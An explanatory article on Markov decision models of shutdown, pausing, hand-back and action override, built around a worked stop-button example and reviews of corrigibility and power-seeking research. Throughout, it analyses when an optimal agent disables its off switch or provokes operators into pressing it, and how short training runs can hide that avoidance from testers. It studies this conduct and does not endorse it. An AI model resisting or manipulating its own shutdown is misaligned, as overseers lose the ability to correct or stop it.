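# Modelling shutdown and temporary hand-back of control in sequential decision models

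## Decision processes and the ways an agent can stop acting

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent sees the state of its surroundings, picks an action and collects a reward. The surroundings then change to a new state, partly by chance. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and engineers, economists and ecologists use it today. It also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. "Agent" means only whatever makes the choices, such as a robot or a program, and an agent "prefers" one action to another if that action scores higher by the agent's objective.

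Over roughly the past decade, AI safety researchers have used sequential decision models to study how an agent that plans many steps ahead would respond to the possibility that someone will switch it off or temporarily take control. The agent's response depends heavily on how the modeller represents stopping and on the reward the agent receives while stopped.

### States, actions, rewards and values

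Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an MDP by four components:

- S, a finite set of states of the world;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a), the reward that the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s.

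Under the Markov property, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects the future. For example, if a warning from an operator makes a later shutdown more likely, the state must record that the operator gave it.

A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A reward that lies k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its face value, and the agent maximises the expected value of

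r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step. A steady reward of 1 a step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The closer γ lies to 1, the more patient the agent.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its value in state s, written Vπ(s), is the discounted sum that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on. That value obeys a recursion:

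Vπ(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) Vπ(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, a state is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted average worth of the states that may follow. For the best achievable value, V(s), the agent takes whichever action makes the right-hand side largest:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman. There is one such equation for every state, and together they have exactly one solution. An agent that picks the maximising action in each state follows an optimal policy. In the simplest case, a single state in which work gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the equation is V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. A computer can approach the same value by starting from zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10.

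When an agent has an unlimited horizon, its optimal policy does not change with time. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that such an agent always has the same expected time ahead of it, so it has no reason to act differently later. An agent with a fixed number of steps left will often behave quite differently on the last one.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent now acts on a belief b, a probability distribution over the states, which it revises after every step:

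b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over the states s that the agent may have been in. The sum predicts where the action has probably led. The factor O then raises or lowers each possibility according to how well it fits the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares running from west to east. The third is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, while the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. If the agent begins with equal belief in the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal, its belief across the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, it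 becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent now has good reason to think it is at the east end, even though it observed the same thing after both moves.

A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that could help it choose. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation still holds. Solving it takes more computation, because even two hidden states give a continuum of possible beliefs. The agent may also take an action partly for what it will reveal. In problems about shutdown, the hidden part of the state might be whether the off switch works, or whether the person reaching for it has a good reason.

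### Four events that people call stopping

A hospital uses a robot to deliver medicines. The managers may scrap it. A technician may cut its power in the evening and restore it in the morning. A nurse may take over by remote control, steer it through a crowded ward and then return control to it. A safety circuit may apply the brakes when the robot's program has selected forward motion. People could describe all four cases as stopping the robot, but the cases differ in who or what determines what happens next and in whether the robot ever selects another action.

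Modellers usually represent scrapping, or permanent shutdown, as an off state that the agent can enter but never leave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent's first move takes it to a room on the left, a room on the right, or a permanent shutdown state. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) likewise treats the impossibility of escape as the key feature of a shutdown state.

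The overnight power cut is a pause. Nobody acts on the robot's behalf, though the world may change in the meantime, and afterwards the robot carries on. Even a pause in which nothing changes reduces the value of later rewards for an agent that discounts. If work worth 10 begins after three idle steps without reward, it is worth 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, at the start of the pause.

During a hand-back, such as when the nurse takes the controls, someone else chooses the actions. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) models one machine under two controllers as two MDPs with the same states but possibly different available actions and transition probabilities. A hand-back can therefore leave the robot in a much better or worse state than a pause of equal length. *Flip-Team* (2026) combines the two regimes in a single system, using a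 variable that records whether the human or the machine has control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) also covers returning control to the machine, which happens only if both the human and the machine agree.

When the safety circuit brakes, it overrides a single action. The robot chooses an action, the circuit substitutes another, and the robot chooses again a moment later. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the MDP so that the executed action may differ from the one the policy specifies. *Discovering Agents* (2022) depicts the same model with an extra variable between the agent's decision and the state. This variable holds the action after any override, and the decision affects the world only through it.

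The modeller partly decides where the boundaries between these events lie. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* points out that an intervention can count as the end of a run: the agent enters a shutdown or override state, humans choose the next action, and a new run begins. This may describe the nurse's intervention well. But if the agent's objective covers only the current run, rewards received after the nurse returns the controls don't count, so the agent will choose as if the hand-back were as final as being scrapped. If the modeller instead keeps everything within one run, the later rewards count, and the optimal policy for the same robot in the same ward may be different.

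A standard MDP contains none of the four ways of stopping. Its transition function gives a next state for every state and action, and Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent collect rewards over what they call an infinite lifetime. The agent therefore chooses an action at every step, that action always takes effect, and nobody else has a turn. The modeller has to add states or change transition probabilities to represent any kind of stopping. The result is still an MDP if the human's behaviour follows fixed probabilities, and the agent can solve it with the same Bellman equation. If the human is also optimising, the model becomes a game, which is how *Flip-Team* treats it.

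Discounting can be read as a chance of stopping. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that the discounted sum equals the total undiscounted reward the agent could expect if the run ended at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the run would have a one-in-ten chance of ending at every step and would last ten steps on average. This chance leads the agent to favour earlier rewards, but the agent cannot make the ending more or less likely. A stop button is different if the agent's actions can change the chance that someone presses it.

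### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses the stop button as a small formal model of the broader problem of corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, which includes submitting to shutdown, being open about its conduct and keeping its safety measures in repair. The paper lists five requirements for the button alone. The agent's objective must reward shutting down after a press, and must give the agent no incentive to prevent a press and none to cause one. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

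*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the list to three requirements: the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The three are hard to meet together. A machine that does nothing never interferes with its button, but it is useless. A competent machine that always obeys its button, but has disconnected it, meets the first requirement without ever having to shut down.

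Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, omits the ban on causing a press, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues were concerned that if being off is rewarding enough and the agent cannot reach the button, it might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different ways of causing a press. A model with a single action called "cause a press" does not distinguish an agent that helps its operators by reporting its own fault and asking to be switched off from one that provokes them into switching it off.

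### The running example

In the numerical example for comparing different rewards and rules, the only decision that matters is at the first step, where the agent chooses among three actions. Each step of work gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so working forever gives a total discounted reward of 10.

| Action | Meaning | Reward at the first step | Chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
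| LEAVE | work and ignore the button | 1 | 0.5 |
| PREVENT | disable the button | 0 | 0 |
| PRESS | cause the press | 0 | 1 |

If no press follows, the agent works at every later step and earns 1 each time. If a press follows, it shuts down before the second step and never works again. The agent can see which of the three states (start, working or off) it is in.

The choice comes from Thornley, who considers an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The press probabilities are g, f and h respectively, with f < g < h. Here g = 0.5, f = 0 and h = 1. Thornley's agent has preferences over uncertain futures and no reward function, because he is describing an agent that has finished training. The example uses rewards so that the Bellman equation applies directly. Interference also reduces reward in the example, since an agent that spends the first step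 on the button does no work in that step. Soares and colleagues include a similar loss in their model, where a manipulative action changes the chance of a press but achieves less on the task.

The example makes the simplifying assumption that pressing the button always shuts the agent down, so the agent can resist only at the first step. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent observes whether the programmers have pressed the button and then picks its final action, which may or may not be to shut down. *Human Control* (2023) also separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. The example still needs a reward per step in the off state, because the agent's best action depends on it.

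## Shutdown as an absorbing state

To represent permanent shutdown in an MDP, the modeller adds a state, off, and sets T(off, a, off) = 1 for every action a, so the agent can never leave it. If the shutdown button is pressed with probability p after some action, that action leads to off with probability p, and the ordinary next states share the remaining 1 − p in their original proportions. The off state also needs a reward per step, r_off, which must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent's choices would still affect its reward after shutdown.

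The Bellman equation for the new state is V(off) = r_off + γV(off), which gives

V(off) = r_off / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step in the off state makes shutdown worth 10 on arrival, the same as working forever. The method in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) instead fixes the value of termination first, which then determines the reward in the absorbing state.

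Reinforcement learning researchers usually set r_off to 0. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) say researchers commonly treat the end of a run as entry into an absorbing state that yields no reward. Whether zero is a neutral reward for a machine that does nothing depends on the rewards in all the other states.

### Solving the running example

With r_off = 0, the off state is worth 0 and the working state is worth 10. Each action is worth its first reward plus γ times the average value of what follows:

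- LEAVE: 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 5.5
- PREVENT: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- PRESS: 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

The optimal policy is to disable the button, although the model includes no reward for staying on. Disabling it takes one idle step, which reduces expected reward less than an even chance of losing all later work would.

Suppose the modeller subtracts 2 from each of the agent's rewards while it is running, perhaps to account for electricity use, and leaves the off reward at 0. Work then yields −1 a step, and working forever is worth −10. LEAVE is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−10) = −5.5, PREVENT is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11, and PRESS is worth −2. PRESS now has the highest value, so the agent causes its own shutdown. If the modeller also subtracts 2 from the off reward, the off state is worth −20 and the original ranking returns.

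| Action | Original rewards | 2 subtracted while running | 2 subtracted in every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 5.5 | −5.5 | −14.5 |
| PREVENT | 9 | −11 | −11 |
| PRESS | 0 | −2 | −20 |

Subtracting a constant from the reward of each running step can change the ranking of the three actions because they lead to different amounts of running time. If a step k steps ahead counts as γᵏ of a step, the agent can expect 10 discounted steps of running after PREVENT, 5.5 after LEAVE and 1 after PRESS. Subtracting 2 per running step therefore lowers the expected return of PREVENT by 20, LEAVE by 11 and PRESS by only 2. The deduction is harmless only if it also applies in the off state, because it then continues forever whatever the agent does and totals 2/(1 − γ) = 20 for every action. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the ranking, because an off reward of zero stays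 at zero.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, the run continues after action a in state s with probability α(s, a). Adding a constant κ to the reward raises the objective, scaled by 1 − γ, by exactly κ times the probability that the agent is still running at a random time t, drawn with probability proportional to γᵗ. In the running example, the probability that the agent is still running at that time is 1 for PREVENT, 0.55 for LEAVE and 0.1 for PRESS.

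Adding a constant to the reward can change behaviour when a run can end early. One set of simulations of human walking uses this effect deliberately. The controller should minimise an effort cost f, which is written as a reward of 1 − f. The 1 would make no difference if every run lasted equally long. In these simulations, however, breaking a limit on joint torque, muscle use and so on lowers the chance that the run continues, so the 1 gives the controller a reason to stay within the limits. That incentive is useful to an engineer who wants a machine to stay upright, but when a stop button can end the run, the same 1 gives the machine a reason to disable the button.

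### Constants that nobody chose

A designer can add such a constant by accident. In one common method, people compare short clips of behaviour and a program fits a reward function to their choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a case in which the fitted function measures how far each action falls short of the best one available, so its maximum should be zero. Adding a constant to this function does not change how well it fits the comparisons, so if tasks can end at different times, an arbitrary constant may determine whether ending is desirable. The paper's remedy is to include the absorbing state in the training data, with zero-reward transitions from that state to itself. This moved the function's maximum closer to zero, and more data moved it closer still, but it did not reach zero.

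Algorithms can contain a similar constant when they add a bonus for varied behaviour to keep the agent exploring. With a finite set of actions, this bonus is never negative if the designer measures it from zero, and never positive if the designer measures it from the most random policy possible. The two versions differ by a constant per step, which programmers ordinarily drop. Milosevic and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, continue and stop, in which dropping the constant can change the optimal policy.

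Ending the model at shutdown causes a related error. Designers often speed up learning with reward shaping, in which they assign each state a potential Φ and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies if the run never ends or ends in an absorbing state of potential zero. Otherwise the potential of the last state remains in the total reward.

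Suppose a designer gives the off state a potential of 20 and every other state 0. Entering the off state then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 20 = 18. Each later step there brings a penalty of 2, since 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, and together these penalties cancel the bonus exactly. But if the designer's program stops counting rewards at shutdown, it counts the bonus without the penalties, and the value of PRESS rises from 0 to 18, above the 9 for PREVENT.

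### How much reward would make the agent leave its button alone?

If the designer keeps the original working rewards and varies only r_off, LEAVE is worth 5.5 + 4.5 r_off, PREVENT is worth 9 and PRESS is worth 9 r_off. The agent disables the button when r_off is below about 0.78 and presses it when r_off is above about 1.22. Between those values it ignores the button and works.

The range is wider than a single value only because the agent loses a step of work when it interferes. Without that loss, the range would shrink to r_off = 1, at which all three actions are equally good. The range also moves with the value of the task. If work yields 2 a step instead of 1, an off reward of 1 is no longer enough, because LEAVE is worth 15.5 and PREVENT is worth 18. A designer who picks one number in advance therefore has to know roughly how much reward the agent can earn. Indifference payments avoid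 this by tying the compensation to what the agent expects to lose.

Standard advice for training agents moves the terminal state's value away from this range. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends lowering that value when rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids the terminal state, and raising it when rewards are negative, so that the agent gets there quickly. This makes sense in a pole-balancing task, where the run ends when the pole falls. But when a stop button ends the run, lowering the value gives the agent a stronger motive to disable the button, and raising it gives the agent a stronger motive to press it.

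### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) found the same dependence on the sign of the rewards in a model with no off state. It studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but cannot run on a real computer. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its world model assigns a probability to each possible percept, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1.

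Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying. With that probability, the agent receives no percept, and since it needs one to choose its next action, it never acts again. In this formulation, LEAVE in the running example would give probability 0.5 to a second step of work and leave the other 0.5 unassigned. Its value would still be 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5.

That agreement holds in general. For any environment with missing probability, the paper constructs a second environment with a death percept that takes up the missing probability, repeats forever once it appears, and carries a reward of 0. Theorem 5 of the paper establishes that every policy has the same value in both environments. The proof splits the expected reward into a part from histories in which the agent is alive and a part from histories in which it is dead, and the second part is zero.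 So an agent can act on the prospect of shutdown without representing it explicitly, and if its designers never chose an off reward, it behaves as though they had chosen 0.

Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that knows its true environment. If all rewards are bounded and non-negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a nonzero value (Theorem 7). This is because death has value 0 and the other action has a higher value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

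Both theorems deal with certain death. They do not establish how much reward an agent would give up to reduce the risk of shutdown, and they do not cover rewards of mixed sign or what a learning agent might infer from having survived so far.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it has a reason to destroy itself once it is competent enough to do so, ideally before it becomes dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own risk and that a safe means of self-destruction would be hard to design. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* adds that such an agent, though fairly safe, would not be very useful, because it would shut down instead of doing its tasks. In the running example, the agent stops at the first opportunity after the subtraction, whether or not anyone wants it to.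 Calling such an agent "fairly safe" also assumes that it has a harmless way to switch itself off. An agent without one might provoke its programmers into pressing the button, as Soares and colleagues feared.

### When prevention pays

Suppose that disabling the button costs the agent k in lost reward at the first step, and that an undisturbed button leads to a press with probability p. After PREVENT the agent is sure to reach the working state. After LEAVE it reaches that state with probability 1 − p and the off state with probability p. Subtracting one value from the other shows that PREVENT is better when

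k < γ × p × [V(working) − V(off)]

With an off reward of 0, the right-hand side is the discount factor times the press probability times the value of continuing. In the running example, this is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, compared with a cost of 1. If the agent's countermeasure only lowers the press probability from p to f, p − f replaces p.

The value of continuing itself depends on γ. With a reward of 1 a step it equals 1/(1 − γ), so at a cost of 1 and a press probability of 0.5 the condition becomes

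1 < 0.5γ / (1 − γ)

which holds when γ is above 2/3. At exactly γ = 2/3, working forever is worth 3, and LEAVE and PREVENT are both worth 2. A less patient agent ignores the button and a more patient one disables it.

A patient agent disables the button even when the chance of a press is small. With the same penalty of 1 for disabling it, an agent with γ = 0.9 does so if the chance of a press exceeds about 11%. The threshold falls to about 1% with γ = 0.99 and about 0.1% with γ = 0.999.

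These figures assume that the button can be pressed only once, before the second step. Suppose instead that it is pressed with probability p after every step unless the agent has disabled it, and that the agent can still disable it permanently by giving up one step of work. An agent that never touches the button then has an expected discounted return of 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). For γ = 0.9, this falls below the 9 for PREVENT once p exceeds about 1.2%, roughly a ninth of the threshold for a single press.

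The condition also suggests three changes a designer could make, each with a drawback. Pressing the button only rarely lowers p, but it also gives operators less control. Making the button hard to reach raises k, though perhaps not if the agent finds an easier way to disable it. A discount factor below 2/3 would work in the example, but the agent would then value a reward three steps ahead at less than 30% of its undiscounted value and could do little that requires planning.

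### Discounting as a chance of being stopped

Kaelbling and colleagues interpret γ as including a chance of stopping, which a modeller can represent as entry into an absorbing state with zero reward. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give as examples a person shutting down a robot, engine failure and the death of an organism. *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* (2023) describes the construction, in which the modeller multiplies all ordinary transition probabilities by γ, sends the remaining probability, 1 − γ, to the absorbing state and drops the discount. The Bellman equation and the optimal policy stay the same.

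On this reading, the agent in the running example can be ended by the risk contained in γ, which it cannot affect, or by the stop button before the second step. Both lead to a reward of 0 forever, but the agent tries to avoid only the button. The risk in γ is the same after every action, so it gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another, although it does reduce the value of continuing and so the gain from PREVENT. An agent therefore has an incentive to resist shutdown only if its actions can change the chance of shutdown.

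For the same reason, a single discount factor cannot represent a button within the agent's reach. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a γ that is the same for all states and actions may be inaccurate when termination depends on either. Milosevic and colleagues replace γ with γ × α(s, a), which lets the discount vary. In the first step of the running example, the discount becomes 0.45 for LEAVE, 0.9 for PREVENT and 0 for PRESS. (They also multiply the current reward by α. The example does not, because the agent keeps its first reward even if a press follows.) The values are again 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.5, 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0. The equations no longer contain the off state, but the agent still has the same incentive. It in effect chooses its own discount factor, and it gives up a unit of reward to raise that factor from 0.45 to 0.9.

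A fixed γ also presupposes that the risk is known and constant. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) works out what happens when the rate of termination is constant but the agent is unsure what it is. If the agent's uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution with parameters α and β (this α is unrelated to the continuation probability above), the chance of still running after time t is

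1 / (1 + t/β)^α

This is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of later rewards falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With α = 1 and β = 9, a reward one step ahead has weight 0.9, the same as with a fixed discount factor of γ = 0.9. A reward ten steps ahead has weight 0.47, compared with 0.35 under the fixed factor. Uncertainty about the risk therefore gives distant rewards more weight, and most of the gain from disabling a shutdown button comes from those rewards.

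### Why a time limit is not a shutdown

Engineers often train an agent in short runs, resetting the simulation after a fixed number of steps so that the agent meets a variety of situations. Pardo and colleagues show that when the task itself has no such limit, the learning program must treat the reset differently from a real ending.

Many such programs learn by bootstrapping, which means updating the estimated value of a state using the estimated value of the next one. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the program moves its estimate for the previous state towards r + γV(s′). If the run has really ended, nothing follows and the target is just r. If the run was only cut off by a time limit, more reward would have followed, so the target should still include γV(s′). Pardo and colleagues describe leaving out γV(s′) at a time limit as a common mistake.

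The difference shows up in an experiment on a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move costs 1, and every run stops after three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a real ending always headed for the closer goal. An agent that kept bootstrapping at the limit learned to go to the more valuable goal, which is optimal without a limit. In a simulated hopping task, an agent trained with bootstrapping at the limit hopped for at least a million steps, though its training runs lasted only 200. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from the same correction, especially for two simulated bodies that often reach the time limit.

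In a study of shutdown, this mistake can hide the behaviour the researcher is looking for. Suppose an engineer trains the agent from the running example in runs of three steps and codes the reset as shutdown. After the first step, the agent can earn at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. LEAVE is then worth about 1.86 and PREVENT 1.71, so the agent leaves its button alone. In runs of four steps, the agent can earn up to 2.71 after the first step. LEAVE is then worth 2.22 and PREVENT 2.44, so the agent disables the button. Someone who tested only the shorter runs might conclude that the agent accepts shutdown, when it leaves the button alone only because so little reward remains after the first step.

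The opposite error is to code a real press as a time limit. The program would then credit the agent with the value of continued work, 10, even after a press. LEAVE would be worth 10, and PREVENT and PRESS would each be worth 9. This is a false estimate of future reward, but it removes the agent's reason to touch the button.

If a task has a deadline, the state should include the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues give an example in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, which an agent cannot do if it does not know the time. Such an agent may also wrongly learn that its behaviour affects when the run ends, even though only the time limit determines this. If it stays in its starting state throughout a run of T steps, that state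 appears to end the run with probability 1/T, but if it always leaves at once, the state appears to carry no risk.

Unlike shutdown, a reset also undoes what the agent has done. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that a reset can restore used-up resources or rescue an agent from a bad situation, and so break the link between its actions and what it later observes. For instance, an agent that disables its shutdown button shortly before a reset never faces the operators' response.

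### Runs of fixed and variable length

Whether discounting gives an agent an interest in when its run ends depends partly on how the designer assigns the reward. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses agents that receive a single reward at the end of a run, which is 1 if they have achieved a goal, such as reaching a target without a collision, and 0 otherwise.

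If every run lasts exactly H steps, the expected discounted reward is γᴴ times the probability of success. The factor γᴴ is the same for every policy, so discounting does not affect which policy is best. If the run can end early, at a random time T, the agent maximises the average of γᵀ over all runs, with failures counting as 0, so early successes count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.9, for example, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.6 after 2 steps scores 0.49, while a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 after 20 steps scores 0.11. With γ = 0.99, the scores are 0.59 and 0.74, so the more reliable policy scores higher.

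Adalat and colleagues also bound the distortion. The discounted score is at most the true probability of success and at least γᴴ times that probability, where H is now the maximum length of a run. A γ of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the gap to at most ξ for every policy. For runs of up to 100 steps and a gap of at most 0.05, this threshold is about 0.9995. Because the runs are finite, γ can also be set to 1, which removes the gap.

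An off state can also remove the distortion. If an agent that finishes early or is switched off waits in the off state until step H, and the designer gives the reward only then, every run has the same length and the fixed-length result applies. This works because the agent receives a single reward at a known time. But in the running example, the agent receives a reward at every step, so the discount factor affects its choice even when all runs are equally long. In four-step runs, the agent with γ = 0.9 disables its button, while an agent with γ = 0.5 leaves it alone.

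## How common shutdown avoidance is across reward functions

Whether the agent in the running example disables its button depends on how much reward it gets in the off state. Even without knowing the reward function, we can ask what share of all possible reward functions would favour staying on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments with an off state, most reward functions favour avoiding it. They did this by counting the places where an agent could end up.

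### Counting end states

Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states, not actions. They call a state a 1-cycle if some action keeps the agent there, and a terminal state if every action does. A room in which a robot can wait is a 1-cycle, and the off state is a terminal state. Their main result concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited run. Rewards collected on the way to the agent's final state or cycle do not affect this average.

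Suppose a delivery robot can reach and settle in any of three hospital wards or the off state. The optimal policy is to go to whichever has the highest reward. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, the off state has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so shutdown is optimal in a quarter of the cases.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If the off state is best, exchanging its reward with that of ward A makes ward A best, and exchanging it with that of B or C instead gives two more orders in which the robot stays on. So for any four different rewards, each order in which the off state is best has three counterparts in which it is not. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every order is equally likely and the off state is best with probability 1/4. With n other end states, the probability is 1/(n + 1), or 0.1% when n is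 999.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all permutations of a reward function its orbit. By their definition, most reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. By Corollary 6.14 of their paper, average-reward agents tend, in this sense, not to stay forever in any given 1-cycle, a single state in which an agent can remain. They may still pass through one, as a robot may idle in the middle of a room before moving on. But an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so when shutdown is modelled as one, an agent whose best end state lies elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether.

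The paper's larger example is the video game Pac-Man, with arbitrary rewards for states instead of the usual score. Immediate death leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the real score.

In the running example, the agent can end up only in the working state or the off state, so under average reward PREVENT is best for half of the possible orders of their rewards and PRESS is best for the other half. The agent disables its button because the designer gave work a reward of 1 and shutdown a reward of 0. If the modeller split the working state into three jobs with separate rewards, the share of orders that favour staying on would rise to three quarters, even with the same button.

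### Power, patience and symmetry

The paper's title refers to a measure of power, which is the best value the agent could achieve from a state, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the remaining total into a reward per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only receive that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which a very patient agent can reach two end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three end states, the power is 3/4.

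More power does not always make an action better. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a state with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3, in which the less powerful state is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions. The more powerful state gives access to one more end state, but going through it is a detour unless that end state is the best one.

The share of reward functions for which shutdown is optimal also depends on the agent's patience, measured by the discount factor γ. Suppose the off state is one step away, while the three wards lie behind a corridor with its own reward. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal with probability 0.5 − 0.25γ. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the off state and the corridor, which are equally likely to be better. With γ = 0.9 the probability is 27.5%, and as γ approaches 1 it falls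 to 25%, as in the average-reward case.

Turner and colleagues need a symmetry to compare larger sets of end states. The larger of the two sets must contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and the agent's remaining options must not share states with either. They acknowledge that irregular chance events can break this condition. Their proofs also assume a finite MDP, an agent that can see its state and an exactly optimal policy. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

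### From optimal policies to trained agents

Trained agents are rarely optimal, and training influences what they pursue. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting argument to decision procedures that range from optimal to random choice. These procedures must be retargetable, meaning roughly that permuting their rewards or other parameters can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another.

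In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use that result to ask what an agent might do in a situation it never met in training. They consider all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call training-compatible goals. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far end of the training levels, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

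Suppose a trained agent arrives in a new state where one action shuts it down, and it can no longer reach any state from its training. The rewards of the new states had no effect on its training, so permuting them gives another training-compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar can therefore swap the reward of the off state with that of any state to which the agent can keep returning. If there are n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. With three such states, that is at least three quarters, the same fraction as in the hospital example.

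A state counts as an alternative to shutdown if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. If the agent can reach a state in d steps and then stay there, it makes γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ) discounted visits. Such a state can be up to 22 steps away for γ = 0.9 and up to 459 for γ = 0.99, so a more patient agent has more alternatives to shutdown.

That threshold reflects an unusual feature of the model, in which the off state gives its reward only once, on arrival. An absorbing off state gives its reward at every step, which makes shutdown more attractive. The swap still works with an absorbing off state if the agent can reach the alternative immediately and stay there. It can fail if the agent can occupy the alternative only every other step, because a high reward received half the time may add up to less than a lower reward received at every step.

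Krakovna and Kramar also explicitly assume that the agent has learned a goal, that all goals compatible with its training are equally likely, that rewards are never negative, and that the new situation is cut off from the training states. Thorstad objects most strongly to the assumption that the goals are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal goats will not treat stealing an albino snake as an open question just because the situation is new. He argues that current AI models likewise learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to unfamiliar cases.

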